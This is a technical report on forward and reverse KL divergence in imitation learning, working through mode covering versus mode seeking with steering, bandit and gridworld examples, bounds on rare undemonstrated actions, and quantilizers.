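# Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives in imitation learning

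## Forward and reverse KL divergence in imitation learning

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent on recorded examples of a task instead of a hand-written reward. A person or program, called the demonstrator, performs the task, such as driving a car or guiding a robot arm, while software logs each state and the action the demonstrator took. A training procedure uses this log to produce a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The simplest procedure, behavior cloning, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a dominant approach to training robots that manipulate objects by sight.

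With one consistent demonstrator, it is fairly clear what a good imitation looks like, but real datasets are more varied. Datres and colleagues attribute this variety to differences in style, situations with several equally good choices, and reasons for acting that are missing from the recorded observations. These unrecorded reasons are easy to overlook, because a driver who swings left to avoid a cyclist the camera missed looks the same in the log as one who swings left on a whim. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, add differences in skill and the imperfect interfaces through which people steer robots. All of these causes can leave several distinct clusters of behavior in the log for the same situation, which researchers call modes.

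An agent trained on such a log could reproduce all the modes, settle on one, or do something in between that nobody demonstrated. The outcome depends partly on how the training procedure measures the distance between the agent's behavior and the demonstrators'. Most of the discussion concerns two measures, forward and reverse KL divergence, which use the same formula with its two arguments swapped.

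### Many demonstrators as one mixture

Before measuring any distance, it helps to be clear about what the agent is supposed to be close to. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) writes data from many policies as a single mixture policy:

mixture(a | s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(s) · βⱼ(a | s)

Here βⱼ is the policy of demonstrator j, and wⱼ(s) is the probability that a visit to state s comes from demonstrator j. A demonstrator who never visits s has zero weight there.

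Usually nobody chooses these weights. Standard behavior cloning counts every recorded state-action pair equally, as *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) points out, so each demonstrator's weight is their share of the recorded data. The default sampler in robomimic, a software framework for robot imitation, draws each demonstration in proportion to its length, according to *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026). If a slow operator needs 30 seconds for a task that a quick one finishes in 10, and each records 100 demonstrations, the slow operator supplies 75% of the training data and gets three times the quick one's weight.

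### The two directions, and the family they belong to

Fix one state. Write p(a) for the probability that the demonstrators' mixture gives to action a, and q(a) for the probability that the agent gives to it. Then

forward KL = KL(demonstrators || agent) = Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

reverse KL = KL(agent || demonstrators) = Σₐ q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)]

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Both divergences are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Forward KL is an average over the demonstrators' actions, while reverse KL is an average over the agent's actions.

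If demonstrators choose an action 10% of the time and the agent chooses it 0.1% of the time, that action's term in the forward KL is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. Its term in the reverse KL is 0.001 × log 0.01, or about −0.005. Swapping the two probabilities swaps the two terms. Forward KL is therefore large when the agent leaves out something demonstrators do, and reverse KL is large when the agent does something they don't.

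Both belong to a wider family, the f-divergences. In the definition that Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, use,

D_f(demonstrators || agent) = Σₐ q(a) f(p(a) / q(a))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL. Another choice of f gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

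The function f also gives a rough way to rank divergences. As the agent's probability q for a demonstrated behavior shrinks toward zero, the ratio u = p/q grows without limit, and the behavior's term in the sum tends to p times the limit of f(u)/u. That limit is infinite for forward KL, where f(u)/u = log u, and zero for reverse KL. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) uses a criterion of this kind, in which a divergence is more mode-seeking the less it penalizes large values of p/q. The minimizer of a mode-seeking divergence tends to concentrate on some modes and leave others out, while the minimizer of a mode-covering divergence tends to put probability on every mode, even if this also puts probability between them.

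### Why behavior cloning minimizes forward KL

Behavior cloning trains a policy by maximum likelihood: it adjusts the policy until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. The link to forward KL takes two lines. Split the logarithm in the forward KL for a state s:

KL(p(·|s) || q(·|s)) = Σₐ p(a|s) log p(a|s) − Σₐ p(a|s) log q(a|s)

The first sum depends only on the demonstrators, so changing the agent doesn't affect it. Minimizing the forward KL therefore means maximizing the second sum, the average log-probability that the agent gives to demonstrators' actions. We don't know p(a|s) exactly, but the recorded actions are samples from it. In *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, Xu, Li and Yu (2019) replace the average with a sum over recorded state-action pairs, which gives the usual behavior-cloning loss, −Σ log q(a|s). Datres and colleagues note that with unlimited data,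 this objective and the forward KL differ only by a constant, so behavior cloning minimizes the forward KL averaged over the states that demonstrators visit.

Ke and colleagues derive the same result from whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of its starting state, the policy's action probabilities, and the environment's transition probabilities. Dividing the demonstrators' trajectory probability by the agent's cancels the starting-state and transition probabilities, leaving only the action probabilities. This is why behavior cloning can learn from a fixed log without running the agent.

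The same cancellation works for reverse KL, but the average is then over states the agent visits, and computing it requires the demonstrators' action probabilities in those states, which a log of demonstrations may not cover. One of Ke and colleagues' solutions assumes that an expert is available during training to answer queries.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes averaging over distinct strategies from the distribution shift that occurs when a policy's own actions take it to states missing from the demonstrations. Reversing the KL divergence while still training only on demonstrated states addresses the averaging but not the shift. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) matches how often the agent and demonstrators visit each state-action pair, and its objective corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on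 Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) stresses that GAIL therefore differs from behavior cloning in both the divergence it uses and the distribution it matches. Comparing the two methods cannot by itself show what the divergence contributes.

### Two ways around an obstacle

Ke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. In a numerical version of this example, the action is a steering value, where −1 is a clear pass on the left and +1 is a clear pass on the right. Half of the drivers have steering values centered on −1 and half on +1, each group with a standard deviation (the "spread" from here on) of 0.2. Values between −0.5 and 0.5 take the car into the obstacle, and the drivers' values fall in this range about 0.6% of the time.

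Now suppose the agent's policy is a single Gaussian with adjustable mean and spread. The policy class is then restricted, because the set of policies the model can represent excludes the drivers' two-humped distribution.

The forward KL fit has an exact solution. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic in the action, so the average log-likelihood depends on the data only through their mean and variance, and the best Gaussian matches both (Zhang, Bird and colleagues, 2019, *Variational f-divergence Minimization*). For the drivers, the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.2² + 1² = 1.04, a standard deviation of about 1.02. About 38% of this agent's actions fall between −0.5 and 0.5, roughly sixty times the drivers' rate.

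The forward KL averages over drivers' actions, and drivers rarely steer into the middle, so the middle contributes almost nothing to the average. Probability placed there still carries an indirect penalty, because it is no longer available at the sides. But a single Gaussian centered on one side does much worse, since it gives the actions of the other half of the drivers a probability close to zero.

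The reverse KL fit covers one side, with a mean of 1 (or −1) and a spread of 0.2. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on compressing video generators, proves that when the components of a mixture do not overlap, a fit that copies only one component of weight w has a reverse KL of −log w. Here w is one half, so the reverse KL is log 2, about 0.69 nats. The two groups of drivers overlap too little to change this figure.

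The reverse KL is log 2 because the agent is twice as likely as the drivers to steer right. The drivers who steer left add nothing to it, since it averages only over the agent's actions and the agent never steers left.

The table compares four policies. The last is a mixture of two Gaussians, one on each side, and so lies outside the single-Gaussian class.

| Policy | Left / middle / right | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
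|---|---|---|---|
| Wide Gaussian, mean 0, spread 1.02 | 31% / 38% / 31% | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Narrow Gaussian, mean 0, spread 0.2 | 0.6% / 98.8% / 0.6% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Copy of the right-hand drivers | 0% / 0.6% / 99.4% | 24.3 | 0.69 |
| Two-Gaussian mixture | 49.7% / 0.6% / 49.7% | 0 | 0 |

The narrow Gaussian in the middle represents the many behavior-cloning policies that have a fixed spread or none at all. Training with a squared-error loss amounts to fitting a Gaussian of fixed spread. If the spread has to be 0.2, the forward KL is 11.8 nats in the middle and 24.3 at a side, so the best fit is in the middle and drives into the obstacle almost every time. This is the crash in Ke and colleagues' illustration, where the learner is a Gaussian with fixed variance.

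Forward and reverse KL give such different results here only because the two groups of drivers are far apart relative to their spread. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture under five divergences. The best forward KL fit had a mean of 1.01 and a spread of 1.83, the best reverse KL fit had a mean of 1.58 and a spread of 1.63, and the Jensen-Shannon fit was between them on both measures. The fit changed gradually from one divergence to another, presumably because their mixture had no deep gap in the middle.

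### Covering is not averaging

An agent covers the modes if it gives each one substantial probability, and averages them if it produces actions between them that no demonstrator takes. The common claim that agents trained with forward KL crash because they "cover the modes" conflates the two. Datres and colleagues define the modes in a state as finitely many sets of actions with a gap between any two, and count a mode as represented when the policy's probability of choosing an action in its set exceeds a chosen threshold. Averaging then appears separately, as the probability of choosing an action outside all the sets.

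The four policies differ on those two measures. The wide Gaussian covers both sides but also averages. The narrow Gaussian in the middle averages and covers neither side, although it too is a forward KL fit. The copy of the right-hand drivers neither covers both sides nor averages. The two-Gaussian mixture covers both sides and puts no more probability in the middle than the drivers do, and it is the forward KL optimum when the policy class includes it. Such classes are used in practice. For example, the robot policies in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* output a mixture of Gaussians.

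The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Ke and colleagues describe mode-covering as covering both modes and the region between them, which makes averaging part of the definition. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) uses "mode collapse" for a policy that averages over diverse strategies. More often, "mode collapse" means that a policy has lost some of the demonstrated modes, whatever the cause, and the term has that meaning in the rest of this report.

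### When the choice of divergence matters

The last row of the table holds in general. For any f-divergence, convexity gives

Σ q f(p/q) ≥ f(Σ q · p/q) = f(1) = 0

and, for every f that matters here, equality holds only when p and q are the same distribution. If the policy class contains the demonstrators' mixture, that mixture is therefore the unique minimizer of forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and the rest. Ghasemipour and colleagues make the same observation about behavior cloning and its adversarial rivals: at the optimum both recover the expert policy exactly. Behavior cloning pins the policy down only in states that demonstrators visit, but in the ideal case that is enough, because an agent that starts where they start and acts as they act never goes anywhere else.

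So the direction of the KL can matter only where this ideal fails. It can fail in three ways.

The steering example has a restricted policy class. Goodfellow uses nearly the same picture in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a classifier. He notes that the difference between the directions is most obvious when the model has too little capacity for the data. Large neural networks are less restricted, but some limits remain. Many modern policies turn a random Gaussian draw into an action through a smooth function, and Datres and colleagues show that smoothness limits how many separate modes such a function can cover. In the steering example, the function has to rise from −0.5 to 0.5 near the middle of the Gaussian. If its slope never exceeds 10, at least about 4% of the draws land in the gap. Matching the drivers' 0.6%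 requires a slope of more than 60.

Reverse KL is harder to estimate than forward KL from a finite log of demonstrations. Forward KL requires only an average over the recorded points. Reverse KL requires the demonstrators' probability of whatever action the agent produces, and any action not in the log has zero probability under the recorded data. As Zhang and colleagues note, this means reverse KL is not even well defined. They add noise to both distributions, which spreads each recorded point into a small cloud. Ke and colleagues instead train a classifier-like network to estimate a lower bound on the divergence, but they acknowledge that for reverse KL the function the network has to learn is unbounded and may take exponentially many samples to learn. In practice, minimizing reverse KL therefore means minimizing an estimate of it, which can be poor.

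Forward KL also has trouble with small driving logs. When states are continuous, each exact state usually appears only once, with one action. The network can therefore represent disagreement between two drivers in similar situations only by treating neighboring states alike. A network flexible enough to tell those states apart can fit the log perfectly and still miss the disagreement.

Even with a rich policy class and plenty of data, training may stop short of the minimum. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network with reverse KL on seven Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, and it found all seven. The formula for the loss is consistent with this result. An agent that spreads itself evenly over m of K equally common modes has a reverse KL of log(K/m), so each extra mode lowers the loss, from log 7 for one cluster to zero for all seven. But to get this result, they started with a lot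 of added noise and reduced it tenfold during training, so that distant clusters could influence the model early on. For images of handwritten digits, they first trained with forward KL for 20 epochs to keep the model from collapsing during the reverse KL phase.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that GANs often generate fewer modes than their capacity allows, even when trained to minimize forward KL. Goodfellow therefore attributes the problem to a defect in the training procedure. Similarly, if an imitation agent has lost some of its demonstrators' modes, that is weak evidence about which divergence its designers chose.

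A policy that looks only at the current state can match every action probability exactly and still produce sequences that nobody demonstrated. Suppose one driver passes two obstacles on the left, another passes both on the right, and they return to the same line in between. A policy that mixes the two equally goes left and then right in a quarter of its runs, and right and then left in another quarter. More generally, Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between state-action distributions is never larger than the divergence between whole trajectories, because dropping the order of events loses information. Policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at once recover some of that order.

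### Bounded and predictable

People who prefer reverse KL for imitation tend to cite safety. Ke and colleagues write that an agent that always turns left, or always right, fails in a predictable and safe way, because demonstrators have already shown similar trajectories. This argument conflates predictability with safety.

Here, a bounded agent is one that seldom does what its demonstrators never or hardly ever do. In the steering example, this is measured by the share of actions in the middle, with the drivers' own 0.6% as the benchmark. A predictable agent is one whose choice among demonstrated behaviors can be foreseen from the data and stays the same across training runs. This is measured by how much the left and right shares change when the agent is retrained from a different random start.

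The reverse KL fit is bounded but, with evenly split drivers, not predictable, because the left and right fits are equally deep minima of the reverse KL. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) finds the same two minima in a one-dimensional example when the modes are far enough apart, and Ke and colleagues say that the side depends on the initialization and the mixture proportions. The wide Gaussian is predictable but not bounded. Anyone with the data can compute it in advance, and every successful training run gives the same answer, but 38% of its actions hit the obstacle. The two-Gaussian mixture has both properties if "choice" means the frequencies, which are always half left and half right. But nobody can foresee which way it will go on a given approach, so someone standing next to the obstacle might prefer the agent that always goes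 left.

Uneven data make the result of minimizing reverse KL more predictable, but only partly. If 80% of the drivers go right, an agent that copies them has a reverse KL of −log 0.8, about 0.22 nats, while one that copies the minority has 1.61. Copying the majority is the global minimum here, but copying the minority is still a local minimum in which training can get stuck. The majority also has to be easy enough to imitate for copying it to be optimal. *CoDMD* shows that, for an agent confined to one component, the reverse KL is the misfit to that component plus −log of its weight. Suppose the drivers who go right are erratic in a way that a Gaussian captures badly, while the few who go left are very regular. Once the misfit on the right exceeds the misfit on the left by more than log 4, about 1.39 nats, the reverse KL optimum is to copy the 20% who go left.

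## A three-action choice where demonstrators disagree

Ke and colleagues reduce the steering problem to three discrete actions, so that every divergence can be computed exactly. The agent makes one choice in a single state, a setup called a bandit. The expert takes actions a and b half the time each and never takes c. For the racing driver, a and b mean steering to either side of the obstacle, and c means driving into it.

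The learner has to pick one of three policies. Policy A always takes a, policy B always takes b, and policy M takes a and b with probability e each and c with probability 1 − 2e. Choosing a and b with equal probability would match the expert perfectly, but no available policy does this unless e = 0.5. Ke and colleagues set up the choice this way to ask how an agent should fail when no available policy matches the demonstrators. They argue that in many tasks copying one mode well is enough.

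Others preferred reverse KL on safety grounds before Ke and colleagues did. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020), which also adopts reverse KL, credits the argument to a 2016 paper by Finn and colleagues and to Ghasemipour and colleagues. Ke and colleagues built their whole case around demonstrators who disagree and tested it on problems that a reader can check.

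### The three divergences by hand

The arithmetic here follows from the definitions of the three policies and does not come from the paper.

Forward KL averages over the expert's actions, a and b. Policy A never takes b, so b contributes ½ log(½ / 0), which is infinite. Policy B's forward KL is also infinite because it never takes a. Policy M gives a and b probability e each, so its forward KL is log(½ / e), or −log 2e, which is finite for every e above 0. M is therefore the best policy under forward KL even at e = 0.001, when it takes c 99.8% of the time.

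Reverse KL averages over the agent's actions. For A or B it is log(1 / ½) = log 2, about 0.69 nats. M takes c with probability 1 − 2e and the expert never does, so M's reverse KL is infinite for any e below 0.5.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of two KL divergences, one from the expert to the midpoint of the two distributions and one from the agent to the same midpoint. For policy A the midpoint is (¾, ¼, 0), and the divergence comes to about 0.216. For policy M, writing t for 2e, it is

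½ [2 log 2 − (1 + t) log(1 + t) + t log t]

which falls as e grows and equals A's value when e = 0.25. Above that, M is the best policy under Jensen-Shannon, although it may take c up to half the time.

| Policy | a / b / c | Forward KL (nats) | Jensen-Shannon (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% / 0% / 0% | infinite | 0.216 | 0.69 |
| M, e = 0.10 | 10% / 10% / 80% | 1.61 | 0.423 | infinite |
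| M, e = 0.25 | 25% / 25% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.216 | infinite |
| M, e = 0.28 | 28% / 28% / 44% | 0.58 | 0.184 | infinite |
| M, e = 0.49 | 49% / 49% / 2% | 0.02 | 0.007 | infinite |

The switch comes at exactly 0.25 because the two policies' errors are mirror images there. Policy A never takes an action that the expert takes half the time, and at e = 0.25, M puts half its probability on an action that the expert never takes. A symmetric divergence has to score these errors equally. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is also symmetric and also switches at 0.25. Ke and colleagues associate it with DAgger, a method in which the expert gives the right action for states the learner visits.

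The row for e = 0.49 shows a drawback of reverse KL's strictness. That agent is nearly identical to the expert and takes c only 2% of the time, yet its reverse KL is infinite, while an agent that never takes b has a finite reverse KL.

The infinite values come from exact zeros, which are rare in real data. If A takes b by mistake 1% of the time, its forward KL drops from infinity to 1.61, and forward KL still favors M as long as M takes c less than about 80% of the time. If instead the expert takes c by mistake 1% of the time, M's reverse KL becomes finite, and it is lower than A's when M takes c less than about 28% of the time. Reverse KL can therefore also favor a policy that takes a nearly undemonstrated action many times more often than the expert did. It allows less of this than the other two divergences, but it rules M out completely in the table only because the expert there never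 takes c.

Ke and colleagues plot the three divergences against e, which they call control noise. Their curves roughly agree with the calculation: forward KL strongly favors M, reverse KL strongly favors A, and Jensen-Shannon is in between. According to their caption, reverse KL favors A "except at high control noise". If the expert never takes c, the only possible exception is the endpoint e = 0.5, where M and the expert coincide. If the noise also makes the expert take c 1% of the time, the exception starts at e of about 0.36. For their other bandit experiments they set e to 0.28, just past the point where Jensen-Shannon switches from A to M. At 0.2, Jensen-Shannon would have favored A, as reverse KL does.

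### The gridworld

The second test adds movement on a 3×3 grid with a start square, a terminal square and an undesirable square in the center. The demonstrator goes left or right from the start to avoid the center, and noise (0.14 on the controls and 0.15 on the transitions) disturbs the route. The learner's policies choose one of four directions in each square. As in the bandit, the policy class has no policy that chooses randomly between left and right at the start.

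Ke and colleagues computed exactly how often every policy in the class visits each state-action pair, then picked the policy with the smallest value of each divergence. They did no training, so the result can't be an accident of training. The best policy under reverse KL goes right from the start, while the best policy under both forward KL and Jensen-Shannon goes up, into the center.

Noise presumably explains why. When an agent heads up, noise occasionally pushes it to either side, so it visits both of the demonstrator's routes a little, while an agent that goes right rarely visits the left route. Forward KL penalizes missing a route more heavily than visiting the center.

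These exact results are the strongest evidence in the paper, but they come from two small problems whose policy classes exclude the expert. If the classes included the coin-tossing policy, minimizing any of the three divergences would select it, provided that in the gridworld the learner's movements were as noisy as the demonstrator's. The experiments show which compromise each divergence leads to, but not how often a real policy class makes a compromise necessary.

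### Training on an estimate

Nobody can enumerate the policies of a neural network, and the expert's probabilities are unknown, so a practical method has to estimate the divergence from samples. Ke and colleagues adapt the estimator from *f-GAN*. Any convex f of the kind used here can be written as a maximum over straight lines:

f(u) = max over t of [t·u − f\*(t)]

where f\* is another function, the convex conjugate of f. Substituting this into the definition of an f-divergence gives, for any function φ of state and action,

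D_f(demonstrators || agent) ≥ E_demonstrators[φ] − E_agent[f\*(φ)]

Here E_demonstrators and E_agent are averages over the two state-action distributions. Both can be estimated from samples, the first from the log and the second from running the agent. The bound is tight when φ equals the slope of f at p/q, which is 1 + log(p/q) for forward KL and −q/p for reverse KL. In the f-VIM algorithm, φ is a neural network. Training alternates between adjusting φ to raise the bound and adjusting the agent to lower it. The agent's updates use policy gradients, a reinforcement-learning method that makes well-scored actions more probable. With the Jensen-Shannon f, the procedure is GAIL without its entropy term.

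The weakness is that the agent minimizes a lower bound, which doesn't guarantee that the true divergence falls. For reverse KL, Ke and colleagues point out two gaps between the estimate and the trajectory divergence. The estimate is at most the state-action divergence, which is at most the trajectory divergence.

They also compared estimates with true values across many policies. Among the policies with the lowest estimates, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon were often estimated well below their true values, more so than reverse KL. Training favors these policies because it minimizes the estimate. The researchers suggest the underestimation may occur because an estimator that averages over the agent's own actions misses any action the agent never takes. In the bandit, such an estimator gives policy A a forward KL of ½ log ½, about −0.35, although the true value is infinite. Reverse KL avoids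 this problem because its infinite terms are at actions the agent does take.

That explanation seems incomplete. f-VIM also samples from the demonstrators, so its samples include b. Its bounds for forward and reverse KL are the same formula with the two sets of samples swapped, up to a shift in φ, and nothing in the formula makes one bound worse. Picking the policies with the lowest estimates favors policies whose divergence happens to be underestimated, whichever divergence is used. The comparison also rescales each divergence to run from 0 to 1, so it doesn't give the errors in nats. The finding is about these small problems, and its cause is uncertain.

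If the learner can query the expert during training, reverse KL allows a better estimate. The expert supplies an action in each state the learner visits, so the network only has to learn the ratio of two action probabilities, not a ratio that also involves how often each of them visits the state. One version of this method has a performance guarantee, but the proof assumes that the expert takes every action with at least some minimum probability. The bound multiplies the error in the estimated ratio by one plus the inverse of this minimum, which is 101 for a minimum of 1%. In the bandit the minimum is zero, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the case that motivated the method.

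### What gradient training found

To train by policy gradient, Ke and colleagues replaced the three bandit policies with a smooth family controlled by a single number. The trained policies took a, b and c with these probabilities:

| Objective | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Forward KL | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

They interpret this as reverse KL collapsing to one mode while the others interpolate unsafely. But training with reverse KL only cut c, the action the expert never takes, from 22% to 17%, which is a small gain for an objective promoted for avoiding undemonstrated actions.

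The policy family causes most of this. It places the three actions at neighboring angles on a circle, and an action becomes more probable as the policy's single parameter, also an angle, moves toward it. The reported probabilities fit this family if c lies between a and b and the scaling constant is 2 (the appendix gives 2.5). With those settings, every policy takes c at least about 17% of the time, and the best policy that splits evenly between a and b takes it about 22% of the time. The agent trained with reverse KL reaches the 17% minimum, which requires favoring a or b over the other, so its collapse onto a is partly due to the family's geometry.

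Every policy in the family sometimes takes action c, which the expert never does, so the exact reverse KL to the expert is infinite for all of them and can't be used to rank them. The agent was following a finite estimate of it instead.

Ke and colleagues report similar results in the gridworld, where reverse KL training settled on one side and the other two objectives did not. They also observe that policies trained with reverse KL often had a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence than policies trained to minimize Jensen-Shannon directly, which would suggest that reverse KL is easier to optimize. The bandit policies in the table show the opposite pattern. The reverse KL policy has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.17 from the evenly split expert, compared with about 0.08 for the Jensen-Shannon policy, so the pattern Ke and colleagues observed must come from other runs.

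### Is picking one mode predictable and safe?

The bandit is a hard case for Ke and colleagues' claim that collapse to one mode is predictable and safe, because A and B have exactly the same reverse KL, as the left and right fits did in the steering example. The enumeration returns A only because of its tie-breaking rule, and a different rule would have returned B.

Unequal weights break the tie, but the agent's choice can still depend on which demonstrations were recorded. By the rule from *CoDMD*, copying one mode gives a reverse KL of −log of its weight, so if an expert takes a 55% of the time, the optimum is to always take a. But in a log of 100 independent choices by this expert, b is in the majority about 13% of the time, and an agent that minimized reverse KL perfectly on that log would always take b. Two teams who recorded the same expert on different days could therefore end up with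 agents that always take opposite actions. Policies fit to the same two logs with forward KL would differ by only a few percentage points.

The claim holds in a weaker sense. Once trained, policy A does the same thing every time, so a tester can observe its behavior before anyone relies on it. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a survey of planning methods that sample many candidate action sequences and combine them, similarly argues that a controller that will execute only one sequence may not need to approximate all the good ones. It adds that committing early can prevent "dangerous hesitation" when the surroundings change quickly. The modes in that setting come from the planner's own cost function, so they are all good by that measure, whereas a log of human behavior can contain bad modes. If 60% of drivers pass the obstacle recklessly on the left and 40% pass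 carefully on the right, reverse KL is lower for copying the reckless group (0.51) than for copying the careful one (0.92).

Later work didn't settle on reverse KL as the default. *f-GAIL* (2020) learns the divergence along with the policy, on the grounds that the right choice varies by task and can recover the expert with less data. Designers who use it therefore don't decide in advance whether the agent will cover modes or pick one. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, applied the f-divergence approach to demonstrations that record only the expert's observations, not its actions. They found that minimizing f-divergences through reinforcement learning was prone to numerical instability, and had to change how the method parameterizes the problem before it beat their baselines on low-dimensional control tasks.

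## What each divergence guarantees about actions no demonstrator takes

Infinite divergences like those in the three-action problem are rare in practice. Real demonstrators do almost anything once in a while, and training usually leaves the agent at a small, finite divergence from them. Suppose drivers on a motorway stop dead in their lane once in a million decisions, and we know only that the agent's divergence from them is within some limit. That limit bounds how often the agent can stop dead. We derived the bounds below from the definitions rather than taking them from a paper.

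### A one-in-a-million action

Sort the possible actions into two groups, stopping dead and everything else. Sorting throws information away, so it can lower a divergence but never raise it. This is the data-processing inequality. If the drivers stop dead with probability p and the agent with probability q, then

q log [q / p] + (1 − q) log [(1 − q) / (1 − p)] ≤ KL(agent || demonstrators)

p log [p / q] + (1 − p) log [(1 − p) / (1 − q)] ≤ KL(demonstrators || agent)

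Setting the right-hand side equal to the budget and solving for the largest q gives the upper bound. An agent can reach this bound by stopping dead that often and otherwise choosing actions in the same proportions as the drivers.

| Limit on the agent | Ceiling if drivers do it once in a million | Ceiling if drivers never do it | Largest behavior the agent may drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0 | 9.5% |
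| Reverse KL, 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0 | 1% |
| Forward KL, 0.1 nats | 9.5% | 9.5% | none |
| Forward KL, 0.01 nats | 1% | 1% | none |
| Jensen-Shannon, 0.1 nats | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Jensen-Shannon, 0.01 nats | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Probability ratio of at most 10 | 0.001% | 0 | 90% |

Under forward KL, the term for the rare action is close to zero because p is so small. The rest of the divergence is about −log(1 − q), the penalty for taking probability q away from the drivers' other actions. If the policy gives the rare action a probability of 9.5%, the penalty is about 0.1 nats, whether the drivers stop dead once in a million decisions or never.

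The reverse KL ceiling depends only logarithmically on how rare the action is. If the drivers stopped dead once in a trillion decisions instead of once in a million, the ceiling at 0.1 nats would fall from 1.2% to 0.47%. For the one-in-a-million action, the reverse KL ceiling is about eight times lower than the forward KL ceiling at 0.1 nats and six times lower at 0.01. This advantage is much smaller than the contrast between finite and infinite divergence in the three-action problem suggests. Holding the agent to ten times the drivers' rate would require a reverse KL below 0.000014 nats or a forward KL below 0.0000067, so at that level the two are about equally demanding.

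The Jensen-Shannon rows look worst partly because this divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. A budget of 0.1 nats is therefore a larger share of its range, and the same budget doesn't require the same closeness under each divergence.

The last column covers the reverse case, where the agent drops something the drivers do. If an agent drops a behavior that makes up 9.5% of what the drivers do and scales up the rest, its reverse KL is 0.1 nats and its forward KL is infinite. A finite forward KL therefore rules out dropping a behavior entirely, but the agent can still make it rare. At a forward KL of 0.1 nats, it can cut a behavior that drivers show 10% of the time to about 1.7%.

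Engineers usually can't check which row of the table applies, because the behavior-cloning loss on held-out data equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the demonstrators' actions, and that entropy is unknown. The same low loss is compatible with a forward KL of 0.01 or 0.1 nats.

### Budgets over a whole episode

These ceilings apply to a single decision. The KL divergence between two distributions over full episodes is the sum of the expected per-step divergences, because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum. An agent that averages 0.1 nats per step therefore diverges from its demonstrators by 10 nats over a 100-step episode.

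A limit of 10 nats is loose. If an event occurs in one in a million of the drivers' episodes, a reverse KL of 10 nats allows it in up to about 76% of the agent's episodes, and a forward KL of 10 nats allows it in all but one in 22,000. At 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, reverse KL no longer limits the event, and the agent can cause it in every episode.

The agent can also match the demonstrators for 99 steps of a 100-step episode and put all its divergence into the remaining one, so the per-step average is a poor guide to the worst step. Keeping the whole episode within 0.1 nats means averaging at most 0.001 nats per step.

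### Capping the probability ratio

Both directions of KL divergence share a weakness because they average over actions. The alternative is to limit each action separately, so that the agent takes no action more than, for example, ten times as often as the demonstrators do. If the demonstrators take an action one time in a million, the agent can then take it at most one time in 100,000.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is an agent that ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top n%, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The trusted distribution could be the actions people take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, so each action it keeps becomes ten times as probable as it was in the trusted distribution. Taylor shows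 that its expected cost, which covers harms the utility function leaves out, is at most ten times that of sampling from the trusted distribution.

This agent's reverse KL from its demonstrators is log 10, about 2.3 nats, which is 23 times the 0.1-nat budget in the table. Yet its ceiling on the one-in-a-million action is over a thousand times lower than the one that budget gives. If we knew only the 2.3 nats, the ceiling would be about 20%. So two agents with the same reverse KL can differ enormously in how often they take an action demonstrators almost never take, depending on whether the divergence comes from dropping common behavior or adding rare behavior.

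A quantilizer with a cap of 10 can discard 90% of what the demonstrators do. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post that restates Taylor's results, examines when this is acceptable. If hidden effects can only be harmful, and demonstrators cause little hidden harm on average, then no strategy with the same cap achieves more expected utility than a quantilizer. If some actions also have large hidden benefits, the guarantee no longer holds, because the quantilizer may have dropped those actions. When hidden effects are unbounded in both directions, the post concludes that only copying the demonstrators' distribution gives any lower bound on the outcome. The last column of the table therefore also matters for safety.

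The same post warns against rewarding an agent for utility plus a multiple of the chosen action's log-probability under the demonstrators. Such an agent tends to settle on a single action, and if that action has a large hidden cost, nothing limits the damage. A true reverse KL penalty is milder, because it also rewards the agent for staying random. The best policy under it is

q(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(U(a) / λ)

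where U is the utility and λ the weight of the penalty. The ratio q/p is then at most exp(range of U / λ). With utilities between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.43, that is a cap of about 10. If the utility is instead a sum of rewards over a long episode and ranges from 0 to 100, the same λ gives a cap of 10 to the power 100, which is no cap at all.

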